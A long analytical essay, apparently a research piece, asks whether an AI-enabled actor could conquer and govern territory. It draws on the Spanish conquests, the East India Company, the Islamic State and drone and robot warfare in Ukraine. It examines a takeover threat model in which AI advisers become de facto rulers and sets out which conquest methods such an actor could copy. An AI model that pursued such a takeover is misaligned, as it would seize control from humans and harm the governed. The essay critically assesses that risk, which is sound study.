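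His counterexamples began with far less than that. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and absorbed its survivors. The people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove him out in 1520 with heavy losses, but he captured the city the next year. Francisco Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor at a meeting in 1532 and gave orders through him, and later through a puppet ruler. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

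Kokotajlo stresses how modest the advantages of the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors were. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought one another. Their armour, horses and guns helped, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the difference was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had gained from earlier conquests. An AI system would have no such experience, but he thinks greater intelligence might serve the same purpose.

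In the talk, Kokotajlo describes takeover as largely a matter of convincing people to obey. A newcomer offers them a better focal point than the rival claimants and beats those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. In the essay, he imagines an AI version in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

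### Allies, disease and divided enemies

By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up around 1 per cent of the army. The largest group of allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the terrain. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that indigenous people saw these events as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

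Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential and regards winning them over as the conquistadors' main skill. He still has to explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge of a coalition that could have crushed them. Carballo's explanation relies little on Spanish cunning. In central Mexico, a dominant city taxed its subjects but left their politics, religion and economies largely alone. The Tlaxcalans expected a similar arrangement, but Spain was starting to build an empire that ruled directly. Allying with the Spaniards was a sensible choice under the political norms the Tlaxcalans knew, and in return Tlaxcala kept a semi-autonomous status for the rest of the century.

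Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that Old World diseases were mainly responsible for the conquests. He replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled the capital, that it killed his allies as well, and that he still had to fight his way back in against a huge army. Disease also played no part in Afonso's success. These are good answers about the battles, but Kokotajlo also suggests that disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies afterwards, which matters more for state formation. Because the epidemic killed people on both sides, it left the balance of power roughly unchanged during the war. Over the following decades, it weakened every indigenous power that might have challenged a small Spanish garrison, which made the country easier to hold.

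Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, and that they gained control of the sea largely by default because the great Asian powers cared mainly about land. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions overseas did not use the new tactics and large armies of warfare in Europe. They expanded by finding local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful rulers. On this account, Afonso could take ports for Portugal because the empires behind those ports had little interest in fighting over the sea.

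Sharman's work also reveals a weakness in how Kokotajlo chose his cases. The three conquerors were among the most successful Europeans of their age, when the typical European in Asia was a merchant asking a local ruler for permission to trade. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking, arguing that three such conquerors from one small region can hardly be a coincidence. The cases do show that a small force can take over an empire, but they provide very little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

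### Ruling through the Aztec and Inca systems

The Spaniards could not have governed millions of people themselves, and few of them spoke the local languages at first. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk noted that they worked through local elites and reused existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and that direct control took a very long time. In Peru they adapted the Inca labour draft, the *mita*, to supply workers for the silver mines at Potosí. The first income in both countries was plunder, including a ransom of several tonnes of gold for the Inca emperor, whom Pizarro then had killed. The lasting income came from people who had already owed tribute or labour before the conquest.

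Conquest was much slower where no such system existed. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list centralised indigenous government among the explanations for Spanish success, and quote the historian J. H. Elliott's remark that Spanish sovereignty was "more effective in some regions than in others". The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor or tax rolls for the Spanish to seize, and they kept most of their land until the 1880s.

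The conquerors did not keep the territory they had won. Mexico and Peru became provinces of Spain, although the Crown had contributed very little to conquering them. The Crown sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, and Cortés never ruled it again. In Peru the conquistadors fought a civil war, rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541, and royal forces executed his brother Gonzalo in 1548 after he revolted.

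### From Plassey to the revenues of Bengal

The East India Company resembled a modern AI company more than Cortés did. It had shareholders, a head office and a royal charter of 1600 that allowed it to wage war. In the 1750s it traded from a fort in Calcutta, in the rich province of Bengal. Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the fort in 1756, and the Company's commander, Robert Clive, helped retake it the next year.

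Part of the plan to remove the nawab came from inside Bengal. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* explains that the head of the Jagat Seth banking family feared for its wealth. The bankers and Clive secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. A passage from William Dalrymple's history of the Company, reproduced in Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020), says it was new in India for financiers to plot with a trading corporation to use its private army against their ruler.

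At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's East India Company force had about 3,000 men and the nawab had about 50,000. About 2,100 of Clive's troops were Indian, and 600 of the Europeans belonged to the British Army. Rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder while Clive's men covered theirs, and Mir Jafar kept the nawab's cavalry out of the fight. Twenty-two men died on Clive's side. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* credits the victory mainly to dry powder. Dalrymple, in Open's *The First Predator*, credits it to treachery, bankers and bribes. The second explanation is more convincing, since 16,000 horsemen under a loyal commander would have been a serious threat even to well-supplied guns.

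The Company took £2.5 million from the defeated ruler's treasury and installed Mir Jafar as a puppet. After it won again at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in 1765. The grant gave the Company a legal title from the highest authority in India. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) says it also "saddled" the Company with the duties of a territorial empire.

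Within a few years, 250 East India Company clerks backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers were ruling Bengal, by Dalrymple's count in *Open*. Bengal had about 30 million inhabitants, or 120,000 for every clerk. So few clerks could govern Bengal because landlords called *zamindars* went on collecting the land tax from the peasants, as they had done for the Mughals.

### Famine and rescue

The revenue the Company had acquired depended on harvests. A drought began in 1769, and the famine that followed killed as many as ten million people, a third of the population, according to the Environment & Society Portal, which attributes the famine to British economic and administrative policies as well as the weather. Land revenue fell far short of the Company's expectations.

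The East India Company was also losing control of its staff in Bengal, who were issuing bills of exchange, which were orders for the London office to pay. *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) describes how these bills far exceeded the limits set in 1768 and 1769. *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* (Borah) traces the international financial crisis of 1772 to the famine. The two accounts are compatible, since London could have absorbed one of these shocks more easily than both.

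By 1772 the East India Company had debts of £1.5 million and owed the Crown another £1 million in unpaid tax. It asked the Bank of England for £700,000 and got £200,000. Parliament rescued it with a loan in 1773, and in exchange the Company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territory. UK Parliament describes the arrangement as a lease, under which the Company paid £40,000 every two years to keep governing. An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of its policies, and in 1858, after a major rebellion, the Crown took over completely.

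### How the Company outgrew its rivals

The rescued Company went on to conquer most of India, where it came closest to completing the extraction–coercion cycle. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) compares its finances with those of the Indian states it fought. All of them spent heavily on war, which built the Company into a state while nearly all the others shrank. The combined revenue of India's states fell from about £38 million around 1707 to between £22 million and £29 million in 1800, even with the Company's growing share included.

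Part of the difference was geography. Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against £14 in Mysore a few years later, so the Company had less ground to police for each pound it collected. Roy attributes the rest to how rulers treated the intermediaries between them and taxpayers. Indian states under pressure paid their commanders with land and tax rights, which raised soldiers for the current war but gave up revenue needed for later ones. The Company let landlords keep their estates as property they could sell, but auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay, so it no longer had to send armed men to every defaulter.

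That system took a long time to build. The settlement of 1793, which fixed these property rights, came 28 years after the grant of Bengal's revenues. Roy (2023), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, calls the settlement the Company state's first major institutional reform.

By Roy's estimates, revenue in British India rose from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818. It doubled about every 25 years, whereas the starting case in the growth formula doubled in three years. The Company's army grew faster, from 3,000 men at Plassey to 153,000 in 1808 according to parliamentary records, although Dalrymple gives 260,000 for 1803. Taxes could not pay for all of this, and the Company's debt rose from 120 per cent of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809. It raised nine-tenths of its war finance in India. Like the French kings,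 it borrowed to fight and used regular taxes to support the borrowing.

### The Islamic State's fast start

The Islamic State, a jihadist organisation that grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, is a modern example of the same approach. It took full control of the Syrian city of Raqqa in January 2014. In June it attacked Mosul, Iraq's second city, with between 800 and 1,500 fighters, by most estimates. Officially, the soldiers and police defending the city outnumbered the attackers many times over, but some existed only on the payroll and most of the others fled. By September the CIA estimated that the group had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters. They included Iraqis and Syrians, former officers of Saddam Hussein's army, and thousands of foreign volunteers.

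The Islamic State ordered municipal employees back to work under its own supervisors, so hospitals, water plants and rubbish collection carried on. Until mid-2015 the Iraqi government also kept paying many civil servants in Mosul, and the Islamic State took a cut of their salaries. Some of its apparent local tax revenue in its first year therefore came from the government it was fighting.

Stefan Heißner, Peter Neumann and colleagues estimated Islamic State's income in *Caliphate in Decline*, a 2017 report from King's College London. Their estimates are wide ranges because the group published no budget.

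| Source of income, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and fees | 300–400 | 400–800 | 200–400 |
| Oil | 150–450 | 435–550 | 200–250 |
| Looting, confiscations and fines | 500–1,000 | 200–350 | 110–190 |

Looting, which included cash from Mosul's banks, was probably the largest source of income in the year of conquest. It then collapsed because the banks' cash was a one-time gain. Taxes probably overtook it in 2015, with oil not far behind. The mix varied locally. The group's own accounts from the oil-rich Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor, which the researcher Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi published in 2015, cover one month around the start of that year. Confiscations brought in about 45 per cent of the income, oil and gas 28 per cent, and taxes 24 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the spending went on fighters and their bases.

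An actor that relies on plunder has to keep conquering. The Marathas, the Company's main rivals in India, had faced the same problem. Roy describes how tribute from newly conquered regions subsidised their home territory while its own tax system decayed. When a defeat in 1761 checked their conquests, the home territory could not replace the lost tribute.

### How a coalition broke the cycle

American air strikes began in Iraq in August 2014 and in Syria the following month, and dozens of countries joined the coalition. Aircraft made it dangerous for the Islamic State to mass its fighters for another attack like the one on Mosul. From late 2015 the coalition also bombed oil facilities, tanker lorries and buildings where the group stored cash. By then Baghdad had stopped the salary payments. Early in 2016 the group halved its fighters' pay in Raqqa.

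The Iraqi army, Kurdish troops and a Kurdish-led Syrian alliance recaptured one city after another from Islamic State, depriving it of taxpayers as well as territory. According to coalition figures cited by Heißner and colleagues, the group had lost 62 per cent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 per cent in Syria by November 2016. The researchers estimated that its total income had fallen from as much as $1.9 billion in 2014 to at most $870 million in 2016. It lost Mosul in July 2017, Raqqa that October, and its last village in March 2019.

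The feedback loop that had built the Islamic State now worked in reverse. As it lost land, it collected less money and could pay fewer fighters, so it lost more land. Its attackers avoided this loop because they funded the war with taxes raised in places it could not reach.

### What an AI-enabled actor could copy

All of these conquerors gained territory quickly by taking over tax systems that earlier rulers had spent generations building, and by getting local people to do most of the fighting and tax collecting. In Tilly's terms, these systems were the organisational residue of other people's wars. Control changed hands quickly, but the Spaniards and the Company took decades to build institutions of their own, and the Islamic State never had time to do so.

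Weakly governed land has little administration for a conqueror to take over, even if it is easy to seize. The fast conquests happened where the administration was strong and its rulers were divided. A faction inside a modern state comes closest to those conditions, because it could take over a working treasury without first crossing a border.

AI could plausibly shorten the time a new ruler needs to learn how to run a territory after taking it over. Cortés depended on interpreters, and the East India Company spent years finding out who owed what in Bengal. Current AI systems translate well and can search seized records far faster than clerks could. But they would not keep clerks from leaving their jobs, and a modern tax office is easier to cut off than a Mughal landlord was because much of its money passes through banks and ministries in the capital. The Iraqi government eventually stopped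 paying salaries in Mosul without retaking the city. Older arrangements are harder to cut off this way, and armed groups in eastern Congo still collect taxes through village chiefs.

Recruiting local people would be harder for an AI system to copy. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés after fighting him and seeing how effective his men were in battle, and Bengal's bankers turned to the East India Company when it already had an army. An AI system without soldiers could offer only money and advice. Kokotajlo's scenario of AI advisers is more plausible than one of invading robot armies because both can be valuable. But the advisers would depend on people who could stop listening to them, and knowing how the Spaniards treated their allies could make those people wary.

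The tolerance of stronger states is the condition an AI-enabled actor could control least. No outside power came to the Aztecs' rescue. The East India Company had the support of British warships and soldiers, and of members of Parliament who held its shares. The Islamic State, which no government recognised, faced a coalition within months of taking Mosul. Home states that protected the conquerors eventually took the territory for themselves. An AI company that gained a province with a government's backing could expect the same treatment, probably sooner than the East India Company did, because a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta and a modern government can communicate with distant territory almost immediately.

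## Whether machines can take and hold ground

Cortés and the East India Company both needed large numbers of local people to fight for them. An AI-enabled actor that could send machines instead would need far fewer recruits. But to gain a district, a ruler has to destroy the forces defending it, take their positions, hold those positions against counter-attack, and police the people who live there. In Ukraine, machines now do most of the destruction and take some positions. They hold ground only under favourable conditions, and nobody has shown that they can police a population.

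### The assault near Lyptsi

In the first week of December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only remote-controlled machines. *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* (Mak, Matviienko and Lastovyria, 2025) reconstructs the attack from interviews with the brigade's officers. About half a dozen ground robots, some with machine guns and some packed with explosives, advanced while aerial drones dropped munitions and flew into targets. One small drone carried an assault rifle. The attack took an hour or two. Intercepted Russian messages showed panic among soldiers who faced machines and could see no people.

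The assault used about 30 drones, plus dozens more for surveillance from above, and fewer than 100 soldiers planned, piloted and supported it. Each machine had its own pilot. The units had a week to prepare, rehearsed three times, and began moving equipment to the starting points two days ahead. Boyer's analysis for the US Army, *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (2025), dates the start of planning to July, so that week was probably only the final stage. Boyer counts two machines lost to mud, and Mak and colleagues count one, which the brigade later recovered. Neither account reports any lost to Russian fire.

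Infantry ran in and secured the position as soon as the robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held it two months later. The robots had spared soldiers the most dangerous part of the attack, but the brigade still needed soldiers to hold the ground.

### Destroying targets

Software has most clearly improved drones' ability to hit targets. Drones that can navigate without constant manual control hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones that cannot, according to Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (Breaking Defense, 2025). A unit can therefore often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

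The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast a well-equipped state can now strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026).

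The strikes did not give the attackers control of any Iranian territory. In terms of the extraction–coercion cycle, they were purely an expense, because bombing a district does not allow the attacker to tax it. Such strikes might still help an actor that had an army waiting at the border, or one that only wanted to weaken a rival.

Good targeting doesn't make conquest fast, even with an army in place. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that Rubikon, Russia's specialist drone centre, learned to cut the supply routes behind Ukrainian positions, and that Russian forces used this method to seize the city of Pokrovsk. The campaign took 22 months, relied on repeated attacks by infantry on foot, and gained little territory for the resources it used.

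### Taking a position

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the defenders surrendered and that Ukraine suffered no casualties. The operation went further than the one at Lyptsi because the machines themselves ended the resistance. The Lowy Institute cites Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that more than 100 Russian soldiers had surrendered to unmanned systems over one winter.

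A robot with a machine gun can force frightened people out of a dugout but cannot easily go in after those who stay, so its ability to capture a position is limited if the defenders refuse to surrender. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warns against reading too much into the April capture. Most ground robots have wheels or tracks, while infantry can climb, jump and wade. The commentary expects robots to have their greatest effect in support work for the foreseeable future.

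Attacks since then have had mixed results:

- In July, an unmanned boat carried an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea and released it onto the shore, where it engaged targets. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes this as probably the first mission of its kind.
- In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian effort to push back Russian forces in the Donbas, robots broke into enemy lines and cleared the way for infantry. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) credits the operation with retaking dozens of square miles.
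- In early November, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman without soldiers. According to Russian Telegram channels quoted in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 carried anti-tank launchers, two carried grenade launchers and eight were rolling bombs, and the defenders repelled them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won, but expects a later attempt might succeed because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

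Of these, the operation that regained a substantial area was the one in which infantry followed the machines.

### Holding it

The best evidence that a robot can hold ground comes from late 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* recounts Ukrainian officers' claim that one machine-gun robot occupied a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers present. People serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, or more than 20 times over the mission. Making these visits is far safer than living in a trench, but the robot would have been out of action if left alone for a week.

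More often, machines hold the front by making it deadly to cross. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, found that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Drones spot anyone who approaches, mines block the way, and artillery and other drones attack. Defense News quotes a commander in the 12th Azov Brigade's sector describing areas with "absolutely no Ukrainian infantry".

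This kind of defence can stop an army, but it doesn't give a ruler anything to tax. Bidochko describes supply routes that cross 15 to 20 kilometres of ground where drones attack whatever moves. A strip like that has no markets or harvests. In Tilly's terms, the machines are doing war making, but extraction can't begin until the ground is safe enough for ordinary life. The machines also leave gaps, and the Atlantic Council article notes that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to clear them out.

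Weather opens larger gaps. On 13 November 2026 Russia attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian troops hit that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). A one-day drop of 36 per cent in one side's own figures proves little by itself. But the previous winter, temperatures of minus 20 had iced over cameras and made batteries fail in flight, so an attacker has good reason to wait for bad weather.

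### The people behind the robots

Most ground robots in Ukraine are used for transport. Bidochko counts more than 100,000 front-line missions in 2026 by 20 August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August alone, and its later *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* puts the year's supply and evacuation missions at over 203,000. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, combat makes up only 2 per cent of robot tasks. The robots mostly deliver supplies and collect the wounded and the dead.

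These missions save lives. The Ukrainian General Staff estimated in 2024 that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. But people still have to load, steer, repair and replace the robots. Washington Monthly (2026) describes a group of operators in one brigade's operations room studying satellite images at night to plan a route for three explosive robots. The robots would then drive for five or six hours to blow up a single bunker.

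Operators can lose contact with their machines when enemy jamming, hills or bad weather interrupt radio. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the machine's range and a blast can cut it. Many units use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment that floods the frequencies Starlink terminals rely on. A new ruler who depended on Starlink would also need the continued cooperation of SpaceX, an American company.

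A robot that could drive and decide for itself would not need such a link. But the head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Many machines called autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while an operator makes the important decisions. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. The operational head of Lazar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit of about 1,700 people, told Military Times that one pilot there already handles three drones and could handle ten with more money. Even if both are right about their own units, each person still controls only a small number of machines.

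### Policing a million people

Behind the front, a ruler needs people to guard roads, search houses, make arrests and protect the collaborators whom rebels want to kill. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, a 1995 article by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, is largely the source of this figure and compared past campaigns. British-led forces had reached about that density in Malaya and Northern Ireland, counting local police as well as soldiers. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 repeated the figure as a commonly cited minimum, and warned that any such ratio depends heavily on the situation.

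The evidence for a threshold is weak. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) examined 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with denser forces did somewhat better, but success did not jump at 20 troops per 1,000 people or at any other number. The fast conquerors had far fewer. The Islamic State at its height had between 2.5 and 4 fighters per 1,000 people, and the East India Company had fewer than one soldier per 1,000 in Bengal. Both left much of the daily work of government to the people already doing it, and the Islamic State also used terror to make up for its small numbers.

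An invasion can still fail because the force is too small. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, points out that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about 150,000 troops, while the Soviet Union used four times as many to subdue Czechoslovakia in 1968. That is fewer than 4 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in Ukraine and about 42 in Czechoslovakia.

Under the rule, a territory of one million people would need a force of 20,000. If each member costs $5,000 a year, the total is $100 million, or $100 per inhabitant. Where the average income is $1,000, security would take a tenth of all income, which is close to the total tax that many poor countries collect. So a ruler of a poor territory has a strong reason to replace some of the force with machines. The breakdown below is invented, but it shows which jobs matter most.

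| Job | People | What machines can do now | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols, checkpoints and searches | 8,000 | Watch streets from the air, but not search a house | 8,000 |
| Guarding fixed sites | 4,000 | Watch a perimeter and fire on intruders under remote control | 2,000 |
| Supply and repair | 4,000 | Carry loads on known routes | 2,000 |
| Surveillance and intelligence | 2,000 | Sort video, messages and records | 500 |
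| Arrests, detention and investigation | 2,000 | Translate and search files | 2,000 |
| Operating and repairing the machines | 0 | | 1,500 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 16,000 |

Machines cut the force by a fifth in this example, even though they take over more than half of the guarding and three-quarters of the surveillance. A much larger reduction would require them to replace patrols, which depend on talking to people and judging whether they are lying. Current AI can talk to residents in almost any language. But if a resident refuses to open the door, the operator of an armed robot can leave or use force, and has few options in between. Rulers who use too much force on people they want to tax tend to provoke more rebellion and collect less revenue.

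Better surveillance might reduce the number of patrols a ruler needs, if people who expect to be identified stop resisting. That would lower the ratio even without robots. Surveillance would work best in cities with many cameras and phones, and worst in the thinly governed countryside that a newcomer could most easily seize.

### When a robot is cheaper than a guard

In a 2014 essay for Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*, the economist Noah Smith argued that autonomous drones would eventually cost less than human infantry, and that the few people who could afford them would no longer need mass armies. The war in Ukraine has made his claim about cost much more plausible. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that one manufacturer sells ground robots for about $30,000, or $50,000 with a machine gun. Ukraine has promised the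 family of each soldier killed in the war 15 million hryvnias, roughly $350,000, which would buy seven armed robots.

Whether robots are cheaper for holding territory depends on how long they last and how many one person can run. Staffing a guard post around the clock takes about five people. If each earns $w$ a year, the post costs $5w$. Suppose a robot that costs $P$ and lasts $L$ years could do the same job, with one operator for every $n$ robots. Each robot post would then cost

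$$\frac{P}{L} + \frac{5w}{n}$$

a year, leaving out repairs. The table uses a price of $50,000.

| Annual wage | Robot lasts | Robots per operator | Robot post, per year | Human post, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 years | 1 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | 5 years | 3 | $27,000 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | 5 years | 10 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | 45 days | 3 | $422,000 | $50,000 |
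| $2,000 | 5 years | 3 | $13,000 | $10,000 |

Smith's prediction already looks right for quiet posts in places with high wages, as long as one operator can watch several machines. It fails where robots are quickly destroyed. A brigade working with the manufacturer Tencore reported losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, which at $30,000 each would come to $22 million to $55 million a year. Ukraine accepts such losses because the alternative is dead soldiers, and the table doesn't account for those deaths.

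Robots also lose their advantage where wages are very low, as they are in much of the land that weak governments fail to control. A ruler there could hire local guards for less, and they would know their neighbours. A robot might still be the better choice for someone who feared that the guards would change sides.

### If fewer soldiers die

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that replacing people with machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. In the bargaining model of war that Goldstein also uses, each side gradually learns from fighting how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer. A war between machines still shows which side has better equipment. But a government that risks only machines reveals little about how much it would sacrifice, so its opponent has less reason to concede and the war drags on.

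Gartzke distinguishes conquest, physically taking people, places or things, from coercion, hurting or threatening people until they choose to comply. A mugger who says "give me your money" is using coercion, while one who knocks the victim out and searches their pockets is using conquest. A government needs both, because it can conquer a town but has to coerce or persuade the inhabitants to keep working and paying taxes. Robots help more with conquest than with coercion. If Gartzke is right, people under an occupier that sends only machines may conclude that it doesn't care enough to stay.

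He expects automation to help ground forces most, because combat on land has depended on human judgement in the line of fire. He thinks automation could reverse the modern decline in wars over territory. He also expects armies to target civilians more, because destroying machines puts less pressure on a government than killing its people.

Ukraine is only a partial test, because so many people are still dying there. The war has been long, but both sides' refusal to compromise and their evenly matched armies would also explain that. Ukraine also adopted robots because it was short of soldiers. Livingstone reports that analysts put the shortfall at 300,000. Gartzke instead describes a rich country that chooses war because it expects to lose little.

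*Ghost in the Machine* reaches similar conclusions with a different argument. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that people go to war out of fear, honour and interest, and the paper argues that none of these motives fades when machines do the fighting. Machine wars would be easier to start and harder to finish, and killing people would remain the aim, because human suffering is what changes a government's mind. When two sides with similar technology fight for survival, they escalate until only large numbers of people can decide the war.

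The essay's best evidence is that earlier promises to replace soldiers with technology failed. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army, but they proved useless in small wars. In 2017 a British analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. But these failures show only that people expected too much too early. The essay mainly argues against shrinking the American and British armies, and its claim about mass applies to wars between near equals. An AI-enabled actor that attacked a province with a few hundred unpaid policemen would face a much easier opponent.

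### What military AI needs from its organisation

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies military technology, doubts that buying AI is enough to make an army more effective. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily. A prediction is useful only with good data and someone to judge what is worth doing about it, so data and judgment become more valuable as predictions become easier to make. On this view, AI suits routine supply and administration better than command.

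In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds that companies get their data and clear goals from stable institutions. An online shop works within shared laws, payment systems and addresses, and its customers rarely try to fool it. In war the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, and commanders disagree about what they want. Armies therefore have to build large organisations to supply the data and clear goals that companies get with little effort. *Ghost in the Machine* quotes him as saying that research on future war neglects "the ways in which human societies will behave in unfamiliar futures".

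If press reports are right that the intelligence was out of date, the strike on the school in Minab is the kind of failure we would expect from Lindsay's argument, since faster software lets an army act sooner on wrong information. Ukraine's success also fits his argument. Before robots became common there, the government had created an Unmanned Systems Forces command. It later opened a school for ground-robot operators, and common standards let more than 200 manufacturers supply what works much like a single fleet. Delta, a battlefield management system, tracks the missions, and another system verifies results and awards points that units can exchange for equipment.

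Some evidence also goes against Lindsay's expectation that automation will make military organisations more complicated. Officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Bidochko that ground robots had reduced paperwork and let junior officers decide more for themselves. AI agents can also now do some of the data work that Lindsay assigned to people. They would be most useful to an existing state, which already has maps, schools, suppliers and a chain of command. An armed group could download the same model but would still have to build the rest.

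### Factories, magnets and spare parts

Each robot has to be manufactured, even though its software can be copied in minutes. More than 280 Ukrainian companies now develop ground robots, and CEPA reports that production rose by 488 per cent in 2025. Drone deliveries that once took two or three months now average ten days. Ukraine achieved this with an industrial economy, foreign money, skilled engineers and open borders to the west. A newcomer that had captured one province would have few of these advantages.

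Losses limit the size of a fleet. If a factory delivers 1,000 robots a month and the army loses 10 per cent of its fleet each month, the fleet stops growing at 10,000, because losses then equal production. If the army loses 30 per cent a month, the limit is about 3,300. Conquering another district gives the army more ground to cover but does not raise the limit unless the district has a factory. The brigade that lost two to five robots a day needed 60 to 150 new ones each month to keep its fleet the same size.

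The materials and parts for these machines come from very few places. The electric motors in most drones contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of these magnets, and carmakers in several countries soon had to halt production lines. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. RAND notes that a robot able to find its own way across a battlefield needs a great deal of processing power, which either makes it much more expensive or makes it depend on a distant computer through a link the enemy can jam.

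Embargoes can be evaded, and Russia has continued to get Western chips through middlemen. But smuggling raises prices and causes delays, and an unrecognised ruler would depend on it from the start. Distance makes the problem worse. Bidochko points out that an army fighting far from home has to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it, whereas Ukraine's robots work close to their workshops.

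### Rivals who copy

Any lead that came from software would probably be short. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average 13-fold rate, a rival could afford an AI capability that costs ten times what it can pay after about 11 months, and one that costs a hundred times what it can pay after less than two years.

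These figures measure the price of answering test questions, and motors and explosives do not get cheaper nearly as fast. The leader also keeps improving. But even in the favourable cases of the growth formula, territory took one to three years to double, so neighbours would have time to acquire much of the software used in the first conquests. The same fall in price would also help small armed groups get started.

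Armies copy tactics as well. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* describes Russia as learning fast and reproducing successful Ukrainian ideas at scale, while Ukraine relies on changing its designs before Russia can respond. Russia claims to have carried out its own all-robot assault in Zaporizhzhia. According to Axe, a wheeled robot carried in an explosive charge, then a tracked one fired grenades at the Ukrainian positions, and another laid mines to block a counter-attack.

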